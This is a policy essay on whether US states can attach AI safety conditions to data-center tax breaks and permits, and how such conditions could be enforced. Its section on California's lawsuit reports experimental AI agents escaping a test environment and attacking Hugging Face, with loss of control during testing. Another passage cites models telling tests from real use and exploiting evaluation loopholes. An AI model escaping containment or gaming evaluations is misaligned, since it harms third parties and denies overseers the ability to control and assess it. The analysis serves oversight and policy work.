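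The pledges could also give governments less to bargain with. A town can attach a condition to a property-tax cut only if the company wants the cut. If other companies follow Microsoft and stop asking for tax cuts, towns will have to rely on zoning, where the law gives them less freedom to impose conditions about AI.

OpenAI has previously accepted that a state may ask for something related to AI itself in return for subsidies. In a policy paper, OpenAI (2024) suggested that states subsidizing AI infrastructure could require companies to share some of the computing power with public universities. That condition would cost a company money but would not limit what it does with its models.

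### What Anthropic wants from permitting

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) asks the federal government to speed up approvals and offers no model testing in return, even though Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about the dangers of AI.

Anthropic expected training a single frontier model to require a two-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028. Construction takes up to two years, so a site that opens in 2028 would need its permits by 2026. State and local zoning can take years and is among the most common reasons energy projects fail.

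Anthropic's main solution is to build on Defense and Energy Department land, where state and local zoning doesn't apply. These sites would still need federal environmental review, but the government could speed that up by studying the general effects of data centers before choosing any locations. The Energy Department could also partner on power-line projects, which would let it approve them in place of state regulators.

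Anthropic suggests that, as a last resort, the president could use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect data centers vital to national security. The energy secretary could instead use an emergency power under federal electricity law, but would have to renew each order every 90 days.

The paper does propose one security condition, but it applies to other companies. Importers of energy equipment such as substations would have to meet cybersecurity standards, because a foreign manufacturer could hide a way to break into the equipment.

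If the federal government followed this advice, states and towns would lose many of the approvals they could attach conditions to. The federal government would gain bargaining power as the landlord, which it could use to require model evaluations, as Biden's order did. Anthropic published the paper the month Trump revoked that order, and may have seen little point in asking his administration to restore the evaluation terms. Even so, the paper suggests that a developer can be concerned about AI safety without wanting to negotiate with a county over its models.

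### The case for leaving models to Washington

Just before the midterms, OpenAI told VandeHei and Allen (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026) that it would ask Congress for mandatory safeguards, which it calls "speed limits", on the most powerful AI systems. In the states, it would propose laws that give residents a say in how companies build data centers and what benefits they receive. A state safety condition on data centers would combine two subjects that OpenAI prefers to keep separate.

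There are good reasons to regulate models nationally. A model is equally dangerous in every state, the federal government knows more about biological weapons and foreign spies than a state tax department does, and a developer shouldn't have to pass 50 versions of the same test. But these are better reasons for Congress to act than for states to wait for Congress. States could also reduce duplicate testing by accepting one another's tests.

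Some people in the industry want Congress to stop the states from acting at all. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, notes that OpenAI's top strategist calls the state-by-state approach "reverse federalism", while the company's president helps fund a super PAC that wants federal law to displace state AI laws. (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.)

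A state could test whether a company objects only to the rules coming from a state instead of Congress by offering a condition that expires once Congress passes a comparable requirement. A company that sincerely wants a federal rule would have little reason to refuse, apart from the cost of complying in the meantime.

### Campaign money and lawsuits

The industry-aligned super PAC Leading the Future received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. But in the midterms, AI-focused super PACs that favor AI safety rules or other limits on the industry outspent industry-aligned ones, $44.4 million to $27.9 million as of November 6, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

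Most of the Republicans backed by the industry's super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Tomorrow Together supports candidates who favor regulating AI and data centers, and its candidates won all six races in which it spent money.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. This is weaker evidence about AI, because crypto groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million total, according to White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

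These results don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won by wide margins nearly everywhere, so many Republicans would have lost anyway. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Still, a legislator who wants to propose a safety condition now has less reason to think that the industry's money will end their career. But state legislative races are cheaper than races for Congress, so the same money might have more effect there.

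A lawsuit can be more effective than a campaign donation, even if the company might lose. Saline Township and Colorado both gave way within weeks of a lawsuit, though Colorado's legislators already wanted to change their law. A county with a small legal budget might drop a safety condition rather than spend years defending it. Grant County's utility district won its case against cryptocurrency miners, but it had a financial justification, which a county would lack for a model-testing rule.

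### Moving to another state

A company can also move its project to another state. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where Elon Musk's xAI plans to spend $20 billion on a data center. Memphis residents still share the same air as the new site. The example shows how easily a developer can change regulators while staying in the same area, but it doesn't show how much the opposition mattered, because Mississippi may have had other attractions.

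The data centers that matter most for AI safety may be the easiest to relocate. Anthropic notes that data centers serving users work best near those users, since distance adds delay, while a developer can train a model wherever it can get enough power.

Moving abroad is harder than moving to another state. IFP warned that American companies were looking to the Middle East, where governments offer cheap energy and huge investment funds. It also listed reasons to stay, including skilled engineers, better protection against theft, and the risk that Washington will tighten export controls on advanced chips. Singapore's pause on new data centers did push projects into Malaysia, but a state legislature has more reason to worry about companies moving to a neighboring state.

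The best evidence about moving would come from a state that ended its tax exemption for the largest data centers and then waited several years. The obvious candidates haven't gone that far. Data Center Frontier's *Incentivizing the Digital Future* (2025) describes several of them:

- Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend its exemption, but the governor vetoed the bill.
- Florida ended its exemption for data centers under 100 megawatts in 2025, in order to direct the benefit to bigger ones.
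- Oklahoma kept its property-tax exemption but changed how the state pays for it.
- Ohio was expected to end its sales-tax exemption in 2025, but it still had one in 2026, when the governor paused new applications.

Virginia also kept its exemption, and its new tax on data centers' electricity is too recent to show much. Legislators keep retreating, which suggests they take the threat of losing investment seriously, whether or not companies would carry it out.

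A Data Center Frontier article claims that 90% of data-center investment would probably not happen without tax incentives. A marketing director for a data-center operator wrote the article, which doesn't identify the analyses behind this number. The claim is hard to believe for the country as a whole, because AI companies would still need the computing power. It is more plausible for a single state, since a company denied a tax break there can get one elsewhere. At least 42 states either exempt data centers from sales tax or have no sales tax.

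### What a one-gigawatt campus is worth

The value of a tax break gives a rough idea of which conditions a company might accept. Oracle valued the 1.4-gigawatt Saline project at $43 billion, or about $31 billion per gigawatt. If a one-gigawatt campus contained $30 billion of taxable equipment, an exemption from Michigan's 6% sales tax would save the company $1.8 billion, and more when it replaced its chips. The newest chips could also cost more than this estimate assumes, which would increase both the value of the tax break and the cost of a delay.

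If the company spreads that cost over four years and electricity adds 5%, as in IFP's estimate, the campus would need to earn about $650 million a month to cover its equipment and power. If a permit dispute kept installed chips switched off, the company would lose that much revenue every month, and three months of delay would cost it more than the entire tax break.

A delay costs much less if the company hasn't bought the chips yet, because it can postpone the purchase and lose only the profit. If that profit is 20% of costs, a month's delay costs $130 million, and the tax break would cover about 14 months of delay. The rest of the calculation uses the $130 million figure.

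Companies rarely publish what audits and safety tests cost them, so the costs in the table are assumptions, set fairly high. They are $20 million a year for an outside audit, $50 million a year for evaluation access, and 5% of the equipment cost for security strong enough to resist government hackers.

The cost of withholding a model depends on the developer's whole business. Suppose a developer has eight gigawatts of data centers, each gigawatt earns $650 million a month, and a new model would raise the developer's revenue by 20%. Holding that model back for two months would cost about $2.1 billion in revenue.

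| Condition | Assumed cost over four years | Worth accepting for a $1.8 billion tax break? | Head start needed if a neighboring state offers the same break with no condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of use | Under $10 million | Yes | About two days |
| Outside audit | $80 million | Yes | About three weeks |
| Evaluation access | $200 million | Yes | About six weeks |
| Security against government hackers | $1.5 billion | Barely | About a year |
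| Duty to withhold, used once for two months | $2.1 billion | No | About 16 months |

A published safety framework would cost large developers almost nothing extra, because California already requires them to have one. The same might be true of an audit for companies that have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The estimate for security costs is probably the least reliable, because some companies already protect their models well and others would have to redesign their data centers.

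The table leaves out the risk that a company loses its tax break through a mistake or a political dispute. If a company thought there was a 5% chance that officials would unfairly make it repay $1.8 billion, its expected loss would be $90 million, more than the cost of the audit. A vague promise to "develop AI safely" could worry a company more than a demanding test with a clear result. A state can reduce this expected loss by naming the test, giving the company time to fix a failure, and making the repayment proportional to the breach.

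A company might also reject a condition it could easily meet because it fears setting a precedent. If OpenAI accepted an audit in Michigan, other states could ask for audits too, and OpenAI would find it harder to argue that only Congress should regulate models.

### If the neighboring state asks for nothing

The tax break stops being useful for bargaining when the state next door offers the same one without conditions. What matters then is how much sooner the company could open in the first state. It would accept the condition if:

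**cost of the condition < extra tax savings in this state + (months saved × cost of each month's delay)**

If both states offer the same $1.8 billion exemption and can supply power on the same day, the right side of the formula is zero, and even an $80 million audit could lead the company to build in the other state. If the first state can supply power six months sooner, the right side is $780 million. The company should then accept both the audit and the evaluations, which together cost $280 million, but not the strongest security or a duty to withhold models.

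States with power available soon have the most leverage. They would do better to attach a safety condition to an earlier grid connection or a faster permit than to a tax break, though a utility commission would usually need a new law before it could impose one.

As local bans spread, developers could find it harder to avoid safety conditions by building in a neighboring state. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that after the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term pauses could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-center capacity. If a neighboring state refuses data centers, a developer has more reason to accept conditions in a state that allows them.

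States could also agree to require the same audit. One audit would satisfy every state that accepted it, so a developer's costs would hardly rise as more states joined. If Michigan, Ohio and Indiana all required it, a company could not avoid it by moving a project from one to another.

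## Would the conditions be enforceable or symbolic?

Most safety conditions would be largely symbolic if a state just added them to an existing tax break or permit. The frontier developer, which trains the models, often wouldn't have signed the agreement. Officials would struggle to notice a breach and would probably never use their harshest penalty, shutting down the site. A state could fix much of this by making the developer sign, requiring an outside auditor and paying out the benefit in stages. Those changes could get a developer to finish a safety test, but they probably couldn't make it hold back a model worth billions of dollars.

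### Four tests

A condition is likely to change what a developer does only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Does the term bind the company that trains the model?
- Can anyone detect a breach?
- Is the penalty large enough to matter, and would officials impose it?
- Does the term add to what the developer already owes?

The table applies the tests to a site like Saline Township, where the developer is only a customer.

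| Condition | Binds the developer? | Can anyone detect a breach? | Is the penalty credible? | Adds to existing duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of use | Doesn't need to, because the operator can comply | Usually, from contracts and usage records | Yes, because complying is cheap | Yes |
| Security standards | Only if it signs, but the operator can protect the building | Partly, through inspections and staged attacks | Yes for the building, less so for the strongest standards | Yes, because state laws set no minimum standard |
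| Published safety framework | Only if it signs | Easily | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Evaluation access | Only if it signs | Easily, because a refusal is obvious | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Only if it signs | Easily, if the report has a due date | Yes | Yes, because existing promises are voluntary |
| Duty to withhold | Only if it signs | Partly, because releases are public but internal use is not | Doubtful, because a delay can cost more than the benefit is worth | Sometimes, if the developer's framework makes no such promise |

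Breaches are easiest to detect when a condition requires the developer to deliver something by a fixed date. If an audit report is due on March 1 and doesn't arrive, an official can see the breach without knowing anything about AI. Judging whether a model is safe is much harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluators could therefore miss a dangerous ability even if the developer gave them all the access a condition required.

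A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, lists this kind of unapproved use first among the challenges a regulator would face.

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know what its models are doing. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it found out days later, when Hugging Face told it. A state tax department probably wouldn't have noticed the attack any sooner.

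Employees may be the best source of information, but California's special protection for AI whistleblowers covers only a developer's own staff who work on serious safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. At Saline, many of the people who can see what the computers are doing will work for Oracle. A data-center condition could protect them too.

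The penalty has to outweigh what the developer gains from a breach, after allowing for the chance that nothing happens:

**chance of detection × chance that officials act × penalty > gain from the breach**

Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance that someone will detect a breach and a 50% chance that the state will then act. Skipping a $50 million evaluation would lose the developer money on average if the penalty were more than about $333 million, which is well below the $1.8 billion that a sales-tax exemption might be worth to a one-gigawatt campus. But if the developer could earn $2.1 billion by releasing a model two months early, as in the earlier estimate, the penalty would have to exceed $14 billion, which is more than any data-center benefit is worth.

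No penalty could cover the harm from the worst outcomes. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), part of a lawsuit against five AI developers, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A condition therefore has to change the developer's decision before a disaster, because repaying a tax break afterward would help very little.

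### What developers already owe

Three sets of promises matter most for the last test.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31 |
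| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None, because the commitments are voluntary |

SB 53's most useful provision for AI safety requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies this duty to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a developer could comply by saying that it makes little use of outside assessors.

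The maximum penalty is also tiny for companies of this size. By the earlier estimate, a one-gigawatt campus has to earn that much in a little over an hour to cover its costs.

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stronger. A July 2025 draft, analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, which the final law doesn't require. Another analysis by the committee lists later changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

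New York legislators similarly cut the RAISE Act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they also removed a requirement to hire outside auditors.

But the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules requiring additional reports. The office might use this power to ask where developers train their models. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

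The White House Accord covers the audits that both legislatures dropped. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

A data-center condition that required a developer to publish a safety framework would therefore add almost nothing. A better condition would require the developer to keep the auditor it promised to hire under the Accord and have that auditor report to the state. This would make a voluntary promise contractually binding at little extra cost to the developer.

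### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California was able to sue OpenAI without a data-center condition. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition law and a nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, and seeks civil penalties and a court order against the company. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the suit blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

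According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 didn't cover the July attack. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Most incidents count only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm comes from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

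The suit shows that general laws can be applied to a developer regardless of which data center it used. The case would have been much weaker if it had relied on a condition limited to one campus, because the state would first have had to show that the agents ran there.

A condition might, however, have helped the state get information. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Other states also wanted answers, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15. If OpenAI had stood to lose a large tax refund for failing to hand over its incident records within 30 days, it would have had a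 strong reason to answer sooner.

### A breach, step by step

Suppose a state exempts a one-gigawatt campus from sales tax on the condition that any frontier developer using it follows its own published safety framework. A property company owns the campus and leases it to a cloud company. The cloud company buys the chips, so it gets nearly all of the $1.8 billion in tax savings. Both companies sign the state's agreement, but the developer, which rents the computers, does not.

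In its framework, the developer promises to test every new model before release for its ability to help build biological weapons. The developer does 90% of a model's training in Texas and the last 10% at the exempt campus. It releases the model in March with the test half finished, and in September a former employee tells a reporter.

The state now has to prove four things:

1. **The framework required the test.** The developer might say that it changed its framework in late February. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a change, so the version on its website in March may have been out of date. The two sides might also disagree about what the framework means. In February 2026 OpenAI rejected a watchdog's claim that it had broken SB 53, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).
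2. **The developer didn't finish the test.** The developer has the records, and it never agreed to show them to this state. Its public report on the model should summarize the results, but SB 53 lets it redact trade secrets.
3. **The developer trained the model at the campus.** The cloud company has usage records, but it may have promised to keep them confidential.
4. **The condition covers this model.** The last 10% of the training is enough if the condition follows any model that passes through the site, but probably not if it covers only conduct "at this site".

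Even if the state proves all four, it will have trouble making the right company pay. The state can demand repayment from the cloud company, which signed the agreement but had no control over the test. The cloud company can recover that money from the developer only if their own contract allows it. The developer owes this state nothing, although California could sue it for up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework.

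The state could also threaten to shut down the campus, but the developer probably wouldn't believe it. A shutdown would hurt the cloud company's other customers, the utility and the local government, while the developer kept serving the unsafe model from Texas. A judge might also block a shutdown over one unfinished test if it cost the companies hundreds of millions of dollars a month.

The most likely result is a settlement in which the developer finishes the test six months late and the cloud company might make a small payment to a local cause. The next developer would conclude that breaking the condition carries little penalty.

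### How well governments enforce promises about jobs

Governments have decades of experience with companies that accept a subsidy and then don't meet its conditions. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, examined 238 state programs in *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (2012). About nine in ten required companies to report results such as jobs created, but many agencies didn't check the reports independently. About a quarter of the programs had no penalty for companies that didn't meet the conditions.

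Officials can also protect a company by quietly lowering its target. Jensen and Thrall (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Sunlight?*, studied the Texas Enterprise Fund, which gives grants to companies that promise jobs. Companies that had renegotiated their job targets downward were more likely to fight requests for public records about their deals. A safety condition could fail in the same way if officials let a developer replace a difficult test with an easier one and the public never found out.

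A vague promise may not be enforceable. General Motors received tax abatements for its Willow Run factory in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan. While seeking one of them, it said the investment would allow the plant to keep operating if demand was favorable. When GM later decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to keep production at Willow Run, but the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order in *Ypsilanti v. General Motors* (1993). It held that a company doesn't make a binding promise merely by promoting its plans while it asks for a tax break. An AI developer that told a township board it was "committed to safety" would probably not be bound by that statement either.

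Wisconsin did better with Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics company, because most of the state's money was due only after the company performed. In 2017 the state offered about $3 billion for a $10 billion factory and 13,000 jobs. Foxconn built far less, and in 2020 the state refused to pay. It did not have to claw back the tax credits because it had never paid them. A new deal in 2021 offered up to $80 million for $672 million of investment and 1,454 jobs. Local governments were in a weaker position because they had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land and infrastructure, and had to rely on the company's promise of minimum property-tax payments.

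Clawbacks sometimes work. After GM closed its factory in Lordstown, Ohio, years earlier than it had promised, the state made it repay $28 million, less than half of the tax credits it had received. But an unfinished safety test is harder to detect than a closed factory or missing jobs, so AI conditions would probably be less enforceable than commitments like GM's unless they were written more carefully.

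### The same deal, redrafted

The state in the example could make four changes.

**The developer would sign the agreement, and its parent company would guarantee what the developer owes.** Without a guarantee, the developer could sign through a subsidiary with no assets. If the developer breached the agreement, such as by skipping a required test, it would also have to reimburse the cloud company for any tax benefit lost as a result.

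**The state pays the benefit in stages.** The cloud company would pay the $1.8 billion in sales tax when it bought the chips, and the state would refund $450 million a year for four years if the developer complied. As Wisconsin found, withholding money is much easier than getting it back. But waiting for the refunds would cost the cloud company about $310 million at 8% interest, so the offer would be less attractive than an immediate exemption. The state could pay interest on the refunds, or grant the exemption immediately in exchange for a bank guarantee it could draw on after a breach.

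**An outside auditor would check whether the developer keeps its promise.** The developer would pay the auditor's fee, but the state would choose the auditor from an approved list, giving the auditor less reason to please the developer. The auditor would see the test records for every model that used the campus, including records kept in other states. It would tell the state whether the developer had completed each test, but would not reveal the developer's secrets. The agreement would include a copy of the safety framework, and the developer could not weaken that version without the state's consent.

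The contract would list the penalties, and repayment would be automatic. A late report might cost the developer 1% of that year's refund, or $4.5 million. A skipped test might cost the whole $450 million if the developer didn't complete it within 60 days. An official who wanted to forgive a breach would have to do so publicly, and the developer could appeal to an arbitrator.

In the redrafted deal, the auditor would discover the half-finished test in March, because the developer would have to show a completed one before release. The developer would have until May to finish it. If it refused, the state would keep the year's refund, and the companies would have to go to court to get it. The state would not need to interview a former employee or threaten to turn off the power.

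The four changes might raise the chance of detection to 70% and the chance that the state acts to 90%. The penalty needed to deter a developer from skipping a $50 million evaluation would then fall from $333 million to about $79 million, well below the $450 million refund. The penalty needed to deter a developer from releasing a model two months early would fall from $14 billion to $3.3 billion, which is still almost twice the value of the whole exemption. These percentages are guesses, but more accurate ones probably wouldn't close the gap between that penalty and the exemption.

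Redrafted conditions also would not cover a model that never uses the campus, unless the state wrote a company-wide term and accepted more legal risk over speech and interstate commerce. The state would also need to find a competent auditor. California's 2025 draft delayed its audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The companies that signed the Accord have only three months to hire auditors, so the first audits may not be very thorough.

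### Can anyone verify what a data center is doing?

An auditor can already learn a lot from ordinary business records. A cloud company's bills show how many chips each customer used and for how long, and power records can reveal that a site is much busier than its operator says. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, so it would be hard to hide from an auditor who could see both sets of records. But an auditor who sees only one campus could easily miss a developer that splits its training across several.

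In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that companies first report their large data centers and frontier training runs to the government. Auditors would then receive regular, anonymized reports on how the largest sites use their chips, and inspectors might eventually check the chips for tampering.

In one method from the proposal, an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer doesn't have to reveal its secrets. Sampling keeps the number of checks small. If 10% of a site's chips were working on an unreported run, an auditor who checked 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of them.

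More ambitious designs would build verification into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor attached to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done or prevent it from breaking a rule. A state could, in principle, use it to confirm that nobody had trained a frontier model at a campus approved only for running models.

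This technology was still a proposal in April 2025. Aarne and Petrie expected existing commercial security chips to be too weak for high-stakes verification, partly because manufacturers rush to release new products. They thought tamper-resistant casings might need a new design. They focus mainly on agreements between rival countries, and a state dealing with an American company could accept weaker proof because it can also use contracts and courts. But a single state is unlikely to persuade Nvidia to redesign its chips, so its conditions should rely on records and inspections for now.

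Security is somewhat easier to verify because auditors can measure it against a scale. The research organization RAND defines five levels of security for AI developers, and the third should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level, though some developers have probably improved since then. A condition that specifies a level would be much easier to enforce than one that requires "strong" security.

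These methods can establish that a developer trained a large model at a campus in March, but they can't show whether the model is dangerous. An evaluator would still have to test it.

### Is a symbolic condition worth having?

SB 53 is the best example of a voluntary commitment becoming a legal requirement. After leading developers began publishing safety frameworks, California's legislature cited the practice in the text of SB 53 and required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. New York copied much of the language. A symbolic condition on a data center could have a similar effect if it gave legislators wording to reuse and showed that a developer could accept it without leaving the state.

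A weak condition can also produce useful information, even if the state never fines anyone. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to disclose which data centers they train their models in. If a few states required this disclosure, an attorney general investigating an accident would know which companies had the records.

Opponents reply that a symbolic condition benefits a company while requiring little of it. A governor could announce a campus for "safe AI", and residents might assume that someone had checked the models. Legislators might also think they had dealt with the problem. Weak first steps don't always lead to stronger rules. California and New York each dropped outside audits and cut their proposed penalties by 90% before their laws were final.

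OpenAI's change of corporate structure partly supports this objection. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, including that a safety committee could stop a model's release. This is a rare case of a government getting a company-wide safety commitment in exchange for an approval. But Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a statement from more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, argued that the deal didn't adequately protect the company's nonprofit mission. The attack on Hugging Face two months later came from experimental models in testing, and a power to stop releases doesn't prevent accidents during tests.

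The objection is much stronger against some conditions than others. Asking a developer to publish a framework it has already published gives the public nothing new, and the developer can still use the condition in its advertising, whereas a disclosure rule gives officials new information. Advocates who can get only a symbolic condition should therefore ask for disclosure and for the state to publish the answers.

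## Should safety advocates seek conditions or oppose construction?

Safety advocates usually gain more from putting conditions on a data center than from blocking it, because a developer that loses one site can train the same model at another. A national halt would leave companies nowhere else in the country to build, but Congress would have to pass it, and a Congress willing to do that could probably regulate the models directly. The midterms made direct regulation more likely, although President Trump could still veto it.

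Some people who worry about AI want to stop construction first and negotiate later, while others would bargain over each approval. Some want to keep AI safety out of data-center politics, and many would rather go straight to Congress for rules on models.

### Halting construction first

The main proposal for a national halt is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on March 25, 2026. It would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", give workers a share of the gains, and protect communities, electricity customers and the environment, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office. Because the halt would end once those laws passed, the bill also sets a safety condition, but for the whole country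 instead of one project.

This solves the biggest problem with conditions at a single site, which is that the company can build in another state instead. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, to try to stop companies from going abroad.

A halt could also help developers that want to slow down but fear their rivals won't. Sanders's office cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also favored trying to slow down, provided other countries joined in. A federal law would bind every American company at once, but not a Chinese developer that uses Chinese chips.

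Some supporters want a halt to construction mainly to gain bargaining power. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues that a moratorium is "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control, rather than the final goal. On this view, companies have no reason to accept demanding rules while they can keep building.

Local campaigners have some evidence that polite requests don't work. When a newspaper asked The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centers used, the city, which had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Google, sued to keep the figures secret (Ruddock 2025, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*). In Tucson, Arizona, developers talked with county officials for more than a year before residents heard about a planned Amazon data center. In December 2025, more than 200 groups called for a national halt. Ruddock argues that even a short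 local pause gives a community time to write lasting rules on water, power and pollution.

Jacobin is right that a government needs to be able to refuse a project before it can bargain over one. But a state that can supply a gigawatt of power six months before its neighbors also has a lot of leverage without halting construction.

The federal bill would also work poorly as a bargaining tool. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, lists the laws that would have to pass before the halt ended. They include government review of AI products before release, measures to prevent job losses, union labor requirements, a community veto over data centers and a ban on subsidizing them. Even if OpenAI agreed to every safety test Congress proposed, it still couldn't build data centers until Congress had passed the other laws.

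### Bargaining over approvals

The case for bargaining is that companies will probably build most of the large campuses they have planned. If a campus is going to open somewhere, advocates who bargain can at least get the developer to agree to an outside audit, while those who try to block it and fail get nothing. Companies also have more reason to accept terms now that proposals are often refused, and a state can make a deal without waiting for Congress.

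Few people have made this argument in public about model safety, though the Institute for Progress makes it about security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind the tax credit for safety research, also prefers rules to moratoriums, but the rules it proposes for data centers don't mention models. Justice's *On Data Centers, Voters Prefer Guardrails and Transparency Over Moratoriums* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, complaining about non-disclosure agreements, secret subsidies and energy costs. Although ARI cares about frontier AI, it apparently decided that data-center politics was the wrong place to bring it up, or at least that residents had more urgent complaints.

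A deal has a drawback even if the developer keeps its side. Advocates who think the next generation of models is too dangerous to train would, by accepting a deal, help provide the computers to train it in return for an audit. They should oppose the campus if opposition has a real chance of reducing total computing power. Advocates who expect the campus to be built in Ohio if Michigan refuses it have much less reason to turn down the audit. Bargaining also depends on conditions that bind the developer, and many of the obvious conditions would not.

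### Keeping AI safety out of data-center politics

Some people in the AI safety community objected to Sanders's bill as soon as he announced it. They expected a moratorium to achieve little, because existing data centers would keep running and companies would use the time to improve their research and build new power plants. A year-long moratorium might delay frontier AI by only a few months.

The critics are more worried about a backlash. Much of the public opposes data centers because of their water and electricity use, and the critics think the complaints about water are often wrong. If voters came to see AI safety as part of the same cause, Republicans could dismiss later safety proposals as left-wing environmentalism. The critics would rather persuade legislators of both parties that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and eventually win a treaty against superintelligence.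 Some critics would be happy if the bill got people talking about a pause and then failed.

Their fear of partisanship looks less justified now than it did in March. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that Republicans were backing pauses too, including Michigan Senate candidate Mike Rogers and Pennsylvania gubernatorial candidate Stacy Garrity. But these were state pauses, which barely addressed dangerous models. The federal bill, which does link a pause to dangerous models, is still a project of the left. Its nine House cosponsors are all Democrats, according to Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

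Purser's main objection in Asterisk is that a moratorium works too indirectly, restricting buildings to limit computing power and thereby slow AI. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that governments can track, but a data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and only the most advanced chips are hard to get. If the United States stopped building, companies would go to places like the Persian Gulf, and it would lose the influence it has over data centers on its own territory.

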